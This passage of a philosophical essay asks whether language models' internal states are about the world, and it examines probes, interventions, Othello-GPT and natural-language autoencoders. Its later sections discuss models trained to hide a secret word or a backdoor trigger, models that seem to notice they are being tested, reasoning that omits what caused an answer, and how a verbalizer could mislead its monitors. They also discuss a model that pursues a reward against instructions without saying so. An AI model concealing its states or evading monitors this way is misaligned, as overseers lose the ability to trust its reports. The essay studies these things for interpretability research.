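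A sceptic could reply that the model is copying how people introduce names, and that readers supply the reference when they look at the picture. One could test this by having the model redraw the picture with its parts rearranged, and seeing whether it still applied the name to the same part when the usual patterns of text favoured another. Success would be evidence, though not proof, that the model had an intention, and that evidence would not depend on borrowed meaning.

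## Whether a language model's internal states are about the world

Suppose a certain pattern of activation occurs in a language model whenever it processes text about Paris, whether the text uses the name or a phrase such as "the French capital". The pattern might represent the city, or it might represent only how people use the word "Paris", including which other words tend to appear near it. People mostly use the word to talk about the city, so evidence that links the pattern to either one usually links it to the other.

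In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared early AI programs to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where definitions lead to more words but never to the things the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same difficulty for neural networks, which compute with vectors. They ask only whether some of a model's internal states are about things outside language, and leave aside whether models understand anything.

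A language model's answers cannot easily show whether its internal states are about the world, because it could write the same sentence about Paris whether or not they are. But researchers can record every number in a network while it runs and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Reading a state and changing it

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Does the model represent the subject as plural? Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test this in two steps:

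1. They train a probe, a small separate program, to work out from the activations in one layer whether the subject is singular or plural. They then try the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about number.
2. They alter the activations to remove or reverse that information, leaving the rest as it was. If the model now chooses the wrong verb, it was using the information.

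The second step is necessary because information can be present without having any effect. A detective might work out a walker's route from the mud on her boots, but the mud did not help the walker find her way.

Researchers can also look for misrepresentation. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "are" after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the activation as plural. If changing the activation to singular makes the model predict "is", the model probably made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner point out that this reasoning relies on a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Without such a theory, we know only that the state caused the wrong verb.

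Grammatical number is a property of text, so a model could pass all these tests without representing anything other than text. A harder test needs a subject that the text does not describe.

### A board the model never saw

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move to F5 is legal depends on where the other discs are. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not mention the rules, the colours or the board.

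The model, Othello-GPT, learned to continue the lists with legal moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Every game begins with one of four moves. When the researchers removed all the games that began with one of these moves from the training data, the model still did equally well on those games.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses this experiment as its main example. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This does not yet show that the model represented the board, because its activations may have stored only the list of moves, and the probes may have learned to compute the position from those moves.

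The researchers therefore changed the activations so that a probe would read a particular square differently. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the model itself used the states the probes had found.

Later work complicated the result. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on the usual tests even when their internal picture of a domain is not fully coherent. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves before choosing one. These findings are evidence against the model having a single general method for tracking the game, but weaker evidence against the claim that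 it represents squares, since a person could also follow a game using a jumble of rules of thumb.

However, the experiment cannot show whether the states are about a board or about text. A list of moves completely determines the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. By contrast, text about Paris or a bridge can misstate the facts, since someone can write that a bridge is closed when it is open. Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict text can lead a network to track something the text never mentions, but it doesn't show that this thing lies outside the text.

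### Places on a map and words in three languages

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geographical information in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. When a model processed the name of a city or landmark, a probe could estimate the place's location from the model's activations. The estimates for many places formed a recognisable map of the world. Other probes could estimate when historical events happened.

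These probes showed only that the information was present. Chen and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Williams describes, altered the activations of two other models. When they moved a city's activation away from the value that fitted its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activation closer to that value helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already performing near their best.

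In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku turned inputs into outputs. They identified "features", patterns of activation that recur across many inputs. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the result into a particular language.

This makes it unlikely that such a feature represents how people use a single word, since "bridge" and "pont" look different and appear among different words. But the feature might still represent a pattern of use that many languages share. Features found earlier in another Claude model also responded to images, which makes a purely verbal interpretation harder to defend. A sceptic could still suggest that they represent patterns in texts and pictures.

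Similarities *between* models are weaker evidence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' internal states become more alike as the models improve because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Landau and Keren object that such comparisons cannot show what either model's states represent, since two copies of a misprinted map also agree perfectly. They also report a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that chance similarities become more common as models grow. When the researchers corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

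### Information that passes through people

On the simplest informational accounts, a state can be about Paris only if it carries information about Paris. A probe is a natural test for this, since it shows how much someone could learn about a subject from the activations alone.

A text-only model has no direct contact with Paris, but the city affects what people write, and their writing shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that many human thoughts depend on similar causal chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have told them. A model that learns from text would be one more link in such a chain.

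Williams doubts that the link is reliable enough, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection if the model's state is supposed to indicate what is happening now, but it is less convincing for lasting facts. A large body of text can be good evidence that coconuts grow on palms, even if few of the writers had a coconut in front of them.

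The larger problem is that a state that carries information about Paris through text also carries information about the text. Fodor's disjunction problem arises too, since novels and false reports can produce the same state as accurate reports. An informational account therefore does not explain why the state is about the city rather than about what people say of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that finding an informational link is the easy part, and they look to the history of training to explain what the state is about.

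### What training selects for

Training changes the numbers in a network to reduce its errors, so useful patterns persist and useless ones tend to disappear. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough like natural selection to give the network's internal states functions. Training adjusts the network toward better performance, whereas mutations are random, but this difference doesn't seem to matter, since teleosemantic theories already allow functions to come from learning.

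It is harder to say *which* functions training gives. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that nobody has retrained still gives "Warsaw" as the capital. Whether that is a success depends on what training rewarded. Williams discusses prediction and human feedback, and we can add tasks with practical results:

| Kind of training | What it rewards | Is "Warsaw" still a success? |
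|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Giving a high probability to the next word that a person wrote | Yes, because people still write "Warsaw" |
| Human feedback | Answers that people rate as accurate | No if the raters check, but yes if they rely on memory |
| Practical tasks | Bringing about a result, such as getting a parcel to the Polish parliament | No, because the parcel goes to the wrong city |

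Training a model to predict text rewards internal states that match what people write, even when people are wrong. A model trained only to predict might still have states about the world, because tracking the facts might help it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that training on prediction is sometimes enough to produce states about the world, and consider board games the most plausible case.

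Williams describes a mechanism that would support this idea. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start with the correct capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Such a model would have one state that tracked the facts and another that tracked what the writer was likely to say. If researchers found both states and could alter them separately, it would be hard to argue that the first was only about words.

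Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on feedback that favours accurate answers. A state that helps a model answer correctly may persist *because* it carries information about the world, which is what teleosemantics requires.

But people can reward only what seems accurate to them, so training rewards any mistake they share. We could say that the state's function is to help produce true answers or only answers that raters approve of, much as a frog's state might represent food or only something small and dark. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection often works through imperfect signs, and that raters who check the facts reward answers for being true. This is reasonable, but the case would be stronger if approval and truth had sometimes differed during training and training had favored the true answers.

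Practical tasks can separate accuracy from human approval, since a parcel sent to the wrong address won't arrive even if someone approved the address. In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on a combination of images, language and records of bodily movement. Some internal states of these systems persist because they help a robot act successfully. Attaching a robot arm to a finished language model would not have the same effect, because training would not have selected the model's states for guiding the arm.

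A reader of their summary, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple controllers until they work. If a history of successful tuning is enough, a tank's temperature controller has states about temperature too. A defender of teleosemantics could accept this, as many do for very simple organisms, and add that a language model meets more of the conditions for representation, or meets them more fully. Goldstein and Levinstein say something similar about robot vacuum cleaners.

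This account presupposes language at its first step. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the most basic contents must come from relations that involve no meaning. A text-only model's connection to Paris does not meet this condition, because it runs through sentences that already had meanings. They conclude that the model's states have non-basic content, which belongs to the model itself but was acquired with the help of others, as people acquire thoughts about uranium. This is not circular if human thoughts get their content in some other way, but it means that such models cannot show how content could arise where there was none.

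### Capitals, colours and the wrong kind of match

Structural accounts require the relations among a model's states to match relations among things in the world. Researchers have found such matches. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in several text-only models with a standard chart of how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but too close to be a coincidence.

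The match could still be a side effect of how people use colour words. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, a model that tracked only the sentences would match the colours too. Williams therefore requires evidence that the relations among the model's states affect what it does, and that it succeeds because those relations match the colours and not merely the sentences.

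Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide evidence of the first kind. They found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activations. Without that vector, it would have printed "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing China, it tended to produce "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism. But where it worked, the output depended on a relation between activations that was much the same across countries.

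That relation might correspond to the one between countries and their capitals, or only to the way their names occur together in text. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so researchers could adjust a model's activations in two ways:

- to match the real capitals more closely, which would bring "Australia" and "Canberra" into the same relation as "France" and "Paris"
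- to match the word statistics more closely, which would do this for "Australia" and "Sydney"

If the first change improves the model's performance more, the model was using the match with the world. What counts as improvement depends on the training. A model trained only to predict improves when it gives higher probabilities to the words people actually write, while one trained to be accurate improves when it gives more true answers.

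In the experiment on cities, Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison. They altered only the match with real geography and judged the models by whether their answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. Their results show that something with the structure of a map affects the answers, but not whether it is a map of places or of the ways people write about them.

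### Interpreting the whole system

For interpretationists such as Dennett, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on whether attributing them to it best explains what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider agents that write software a promising case. Such an agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. We naturally explain this by saying that it believes one of the files contains an error and wants to remove it.

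Agents of this kind also help us decide whether a model's states are about text or about the world. The files consist of text, but the agent's plan succeeds only if its states represent those files correctly. The test fails if the error is still there, whatever people have written about similar files.

Goldstein and Levinstein still doubt that the case is settled. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and it may begin each session with no memory of the last. They consider instability the most serious difficulty. A small change in the wording of a request can lead to very different behaviour, which is hard to explain by a fixed set of beliefs and desires.

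They consider two replies. One is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, with its own beliefs and goals, so we should not expect agreement between conversations. The other is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The first reply works only if behaviour is consistent *within* a conversation. The second is too easy to apply, since almost any answer might please somebody, so it needs evidence beyond the answers themselves, perhaps from probes and interventions.

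### Attempts to explain the mind away

Some critics think such evidence isn't worth looking for, because simpler facts already explain everything language models do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments of this kind.

Some critics argue that if a model really had an ability, it should still succeed when we change the task slightly, and they point to cases where models fail. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said that the mother had died. The critics conclude that these models had merely learned which answer goes with the riddle.

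Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Other failures come from a model's input rather than its reasoning. Models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", for example, because they receive text as tokens instead of letters. A single failure therefore proves little. However, these examples are not evidence that a model represents anything, and if a model failed whenever the wording was new, that would still count against the claim that it does.

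The other argument starts from how a model works or how engineers trained it. On one version, we need not mention beliefs because the model is only multiplying matrices or predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this argument succeeds only if that explanation competes with one that mentions beliefs, and is better. We can explain the road worker's behaviour by events in her brain without denying that she believes the bridge is closed. "It predicts the next token" fits any output equally well, so we cannot use it to predict which new problems a model will be able to solve.

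On another version, a model's history rules out certain mental states. For example, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot express communicative intent because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a critic must show both that these states require such a history and that models lack it. They consider both claims controversial.

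This answer seems less decisive than their reply about matrices. Teleosemantics does make history necessary, and on that theory a model trained only to predict may well lack the functions it needs to represent Paris. But a critic who relies on the theory must also accept that different training could provide those functions. More demanding critics would not accept this. Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

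### From content to belief

Even if a state in a network is about Paris, it may not be a belief. Cells in the visual system represent edges, but nobody has a belief for each cell. Field's two tasks show that a belief needs a certain role as well as a content.

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein have proposed four requirements for belief-like states in language models. The states should be largely accurate and consistent with one another, the same method should be able to read them on different subjects, and the model should use them in producing its output. Several researchers have trained probes to distinguish statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the training statements, the probes did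 worse than chance. They had apparently learned to detect something else that the true training statements had in common, such as being simple and positive.

This is a failure of the probes, and a better probe might still find beliefs. But it shows how easily researchers can mistake some other feature of a sentence for its truth.

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that we may not need to look for anything as rich as human belief. They describe a simpler state, "F-belief", named after Fodor, which requires only an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. An F-believer need not be conscious or aware of its own beliefs. They answer the objection that anything can have beliefs if "belief" is defined weakly enough by saying that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, which a system might have even if human belief involves much more. This is a fair reply, but evidence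 of F-belief is no easier to find, because the causal role of a belief includes combining with desires to produce action.

The evidence that language models have desires is weaker than the evidence that they have representations. Raphaël Millière has argued that training on human preferences creates shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. An agent that writes software does pursue a goal, but one that someone else gave it. This is not a strong objection on its own, since the road worker may have put up her note only because her employer told her to. It matters more whether the goal stays the same when the wording changes, and whether it combines with information as a bee's goals seem to.

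Researchers could test whether a model's internal state is a belief by altering one that appears to represent an error in a particular file. If the state is a belief, the effect should depend on the agent's goal. An agent asked to repair the program should open the file, while one asked to deliver only the parts that already work should leave it out. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that models represent the world is already strong, but that whether models have beliefs and desires is still an open question.

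## Describing a model's thoughts in English

Researchers have to find the state that represents an error in a file before they can alter it, and they usually describe that state in English. The description is harmless if it only picks out the state, as "20°C" picks out a temperature, but the evidence is circular if we trust the description only because we already assume that the model has the thought the description expresses.

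### Labels for features

To find features in a language model, researchers typically train a second network to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large stock. These patterns are the features. The training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the patterns make sense to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The features do not come with names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "Texas". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write such labels and scores the results.

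Researchers often score a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. But a label can predict well by naming something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature stands for. If a feature is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large cities in the southern United States.

Interventions provide a better test. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They would have got the same result if they had numbered the features instead of naming them, so the experiment does not depend on the labels being correct. It also does not settle whether the "Texas" feature represents Texas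 or the way people write about Texas.

### Sentences marked true and false

Researchers train a probe for belief on sentences that people have marked true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers look inside models for beliefs. We can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by asking them to choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A model cannot collect the dollar, but researchers can inspect and change its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

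People have to understand the sentences to label them true or false, but this is harmless because it only sorts the examples. When a probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it detects only the true-or-false tag. The part about Paris comes from the sentence the researchers typed in. To conclude that the model believes Paris is in France, we have to assume it understood the sentence, so we can't use that belief as evidence that it understands its words. We would need separate evidence that the sentence produces an internal state about Paris.

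### Turning activations into text

The leading methods of 2025 and 2026 produce whole sentences about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer any question in English about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says their answers are hard to check because an oracle might use an activation to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then answer from that text.

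Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not ask questions. Their method works like this:

1. The researchers give the target model some text and record one activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
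3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the passages and produces an activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

The researchers score the result as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

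This score does not require the passages to be in English, or even to make sense. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these descriptions before step 1, and later used a penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. The terms the method uses to describe thoughts therefore come from one language model's guesses about another.

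### How accurate are the descriptions?

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. They advise reading the passages for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

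Some themes in the passages have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the passages suggested that it had classified the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

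In another test, an automated auditor with no access to the training data had to discover why researchers had trained a model to behave oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it.

Researchers have also trained models to conceal a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method recovers the word from most of them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three such models that received the same text but yielded three different answers, so the verbalizer can't have been merely reconstructing the text. These are good tests because the researchers knew the right answer independently.

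But a description can be false and still allow good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an autoencoder for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on false descriptions of the training snippets written by Claude. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained in the normal way, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal autoencoder got only 7.6% of its claims right by the end of training. The false descriptions may have kept enough truth to be useful, since Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last words correctly.

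Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Suppose the verbalizer writes "open" wherever it would have written "closed", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reconstructing. The reconstructions will be just as good, but anyone who reads the passages as English will be misled. So a test that only compares the reconstruction with the original cannot show what the words mean. The permuted crossings raised much the same problem, since every sentence kept its truth value although BRIDGE referred to the ferry.

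Denamganaï also tested how useful the passages are to a reader, in this case a language model that had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. A score of 0% meant that the evidence helped no more than evidence from some other conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The reader scored between 92% and 100% when given the transcript, but only 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when given the passages. The passages were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

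A harder task was to say whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the passages never mentioned the hint.

Šekrst and Geld explain such failures by distinguishing a description that identifies a state from one that explains what the state does. Suppose a passage reads "this state occurs with words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor might be able to reconstruct the state from the part about "sorry" alone, and then the part about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

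This matters most for claims about what a model secretly thinks. Anthropic reports that the passages showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed equally common. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. There is good evidence that some state differs between tests and real use, but "it believes it is being tested" is only one of several descriptions consistent with this evidence.

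### A model's own account

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with simply asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test. The question lets the model go back over the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn before, and the answer may not be honest.

Even an honest answer may also fail to show what a model thinks, because models learn phrases such as "I believe" and "I was thinking" from people, and later training shapes how they describe themselves. Šekrst and Geld hold that a self-report is evidence about a state only if the state both caused the report and is what the report is about. If our only reason for thinking that "I believe the bridge is closed" is about a belief is that people use those words to report beliefs, we have assumed what we wanted to find out.

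People give unreliable accounts of themselves too. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants photos of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one, then secretly handed some of them the other photo. Many did not notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices.

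Researchers can create a similar record for a model by adding a state to it themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey, who added known patterns to a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes report what the patterns were about. Such a report is much better evidence than an unprompted "I believe", because the researchers decide in advance which report would be correct. They still need evidence that the added pattern has the content they attribute to it.

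Unlike a self-report, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer. Researchers can check whether it does by altering the reasoning. When they cut it short or introduce errors, the answer often stays the same. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer, the model may not mention the hint in its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning is an incomplete record of how they do it.

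### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Some agents need written text because it is their only memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a file that begins with a short life story in English. A program adds sentences about what the agent observes, and the model uses the most important ones to write a plan for the day. One agent, whose story gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident of the town and asked what activities they would like.

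Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a sentence in the file with P as its content, and that the best candidate for its desire that P is a sentence such as "You desire that P". On their view, the agent's language of thought is English. This would complete both of Field's tasks, because the program gives each sentence the role of a belief or a desire, and English gives it a meaning.

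This view relies on public language from the first step. That isn't circular if English words get their meanings from people's thoughts, but then the agent's beliefs have only derived content, so they cannot help explain how thoughts come to be about anything.

The comparison with a language of thought is also imperfect, because Fodor held that people think *in* Mentalese and do not read it, while the language model reads the file much as the cyclist reads the road worker's note. The file is therefore more like a diary, and what "The party starts at five" means to the agent seems to depend on the activations it produces in the model. The sentence has content for the agent if those activations represent the party, but only for us if they represent just patterns of text.

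Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the agent is the whole system, and that reading the file is part of how it thinks. They point out that many philosophers count a system as having beliefs if it behaves the right way, whatever is going on inside. This is a fair reply about whether the agent has beliefs, but it explains the content of those beliefs by the agent's behaviour rather than by the English in the file.

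One could test how much the agent depends on its file being in English by replacing every word in the file with an invented one and retraining the model to use the new words in the same way. If the agent still organised its party, its sentences would have kept their role even though no human could understand them. In Smallville this test would not be fully conclusive, because the agents also receive their observations in English. The test would be more convincing with a robot that had to arrive at a real place at the right time.

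### Chalmers's log of thoughts

An agent's file already looks like a list of its beliefs and desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to produce such a list for systems that don't have one. This "thought log" would record a system's most important propositional attitudes over time. Chalmers treats this as a version of Lewis's project of interpreting Karl, in which the interpreter may use facts about the system's inner workings as well as its behaviour.

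A log of a model's thoughts needs more than a list of active features. If the features for *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The log also has to record the system's attitude to a proposition, because believing that a war has started is different from having the goal of starting one. It must also cover beliefs that are not currently active, which Chalmers expects to find in a network's weights rather than its activations.

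This proposal does not assume structural mirroring, because Chalmers does not require a thought to have the structure of a sentence. It would if researchers arranged the features for BRIDGE, CLOSED and FERRY into an English sentence, since the grammar would then come from the researchers. The log may include "generalized" attitudes, whose contents could be sets of possible situations or spatial structures, like a mouse's map of its surroundings. Even a thermostat might represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. An English entry in such a log could work like a number on a thermometer. The proposal therefore passes the test, but it leaves open how to work out the contents, which is most of the difficulty.

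Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) do not require a state to have parts that correspond to words. A map, for example, could be as coherent as a set of sentences. A state can also meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

But the criteria do mirror language in a subtler way, because the tag is always attached to a sentence. Angus could use his mental map to choose Liverpool without considering a sentence about distances. A model might likewise use a map to plan a route, and researchers who looked only for tagged sentences would miss the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on many accounts belief doesn't require such tags. So their criteria are better for confirming that a model has a belief than for showing that it has none.

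Herrmann and Levinstein also want a belief-like state to be useful to people. A state that did everything a belief does would not qualify if people could not interpret or measure it. This requirement is sensible for a method of measurement, but as an account of belief it would make what a model believes depend partly on what people can understand.

### Contents with no human equivalent

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take seriously the possibility of such uninterpretable states and ask whether language models can express contents that humans cannot access. They warn against using tests designed for human minds to decide whether a very different system has a mind. As they recognise, we then need to explain how anyone could have evidence of such a mind.

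Most current methods would tend to miss these contents. A verbalizer describes every activation in English, whatever the activation represents. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how its activations affect its later output. This tool would presumably also miss any content that the model never put into words.

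The autoencoders' failure to reconstruct activations fully does not show that such contents exist. Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations is missing, but a few hundred words would also leave out details of the *Mona Lisa*, and the painting is not beyond human understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a more promising case, in which engineers train a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it, but once those methods have found it, people can usually describe it.

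Better evidence would be a state that reliably guides a model's behaviour but for which every English label leads to some false predictions. Even then, the content might be one that humans can think but English has no word for. If we could list the situations in which the state was true, we would have given its content in Stalnaker's sense, however long and awkward the list. Beck would add that the list might still be a poor translation. Cappelen and Dever's suggestion may still be right, which is a reason not to assume that the best available label is correct.

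### Testing one attribution without relying on words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The verbalizer's passages suggested that the model's activation represented the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these passages, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

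The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt affected it and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. We could design a stricter test to compare these explanations.

**The content.** Call the state S. The proposal is that S is true in exactly those situations in which even choices raise the score.

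**The predictions.** Let the model press a button in a simulated room as often as it likes before leaving. This separates "even" from "ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8", since a series of presses has no last digit. Train one copy of the model in games that it wins with a high score, and another in games that it wins with a low score. Their training gives them opposite goals, so we don't have to rely on what they say they want. After checking that S is still present in both copies, we can compare two labels:

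| Label for S | Copy that wins with a high score | Copy that wins with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| "Even choices raise the score" | Even number of presses | Odd number of presses |
| "Make an even choice" | Even number of presses | Even number of presses |

The intervention reverses S and leaves everything else unchanged. If S represents what raises the score, the first copy should switch to odd numbers and the second to even numbers. If S is only a tendency to choose even numbers, both copies should choose odd numbers. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect.

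S might instead represent only the instructions' claim about even choices. An experimenter could test this by giving the model false instructions and letting it play enough rounds to learn that odd choices raise the score. S should reverse as the results come in if it represents how the game works, but stay the same if it represents only the instructions.

The researchers would describe all this in English, but the predictions are about how many times the model presses a button. None of them depends on what the model writes or on what an English sentence means. If S passed, "even choices raise the score" would be a better label than its rivals. Somebody might still prefer "choices that divide into pairs raise the score", but that label is true in all the same situations, so on Stalnaker's view of content the two would differ only in wording.
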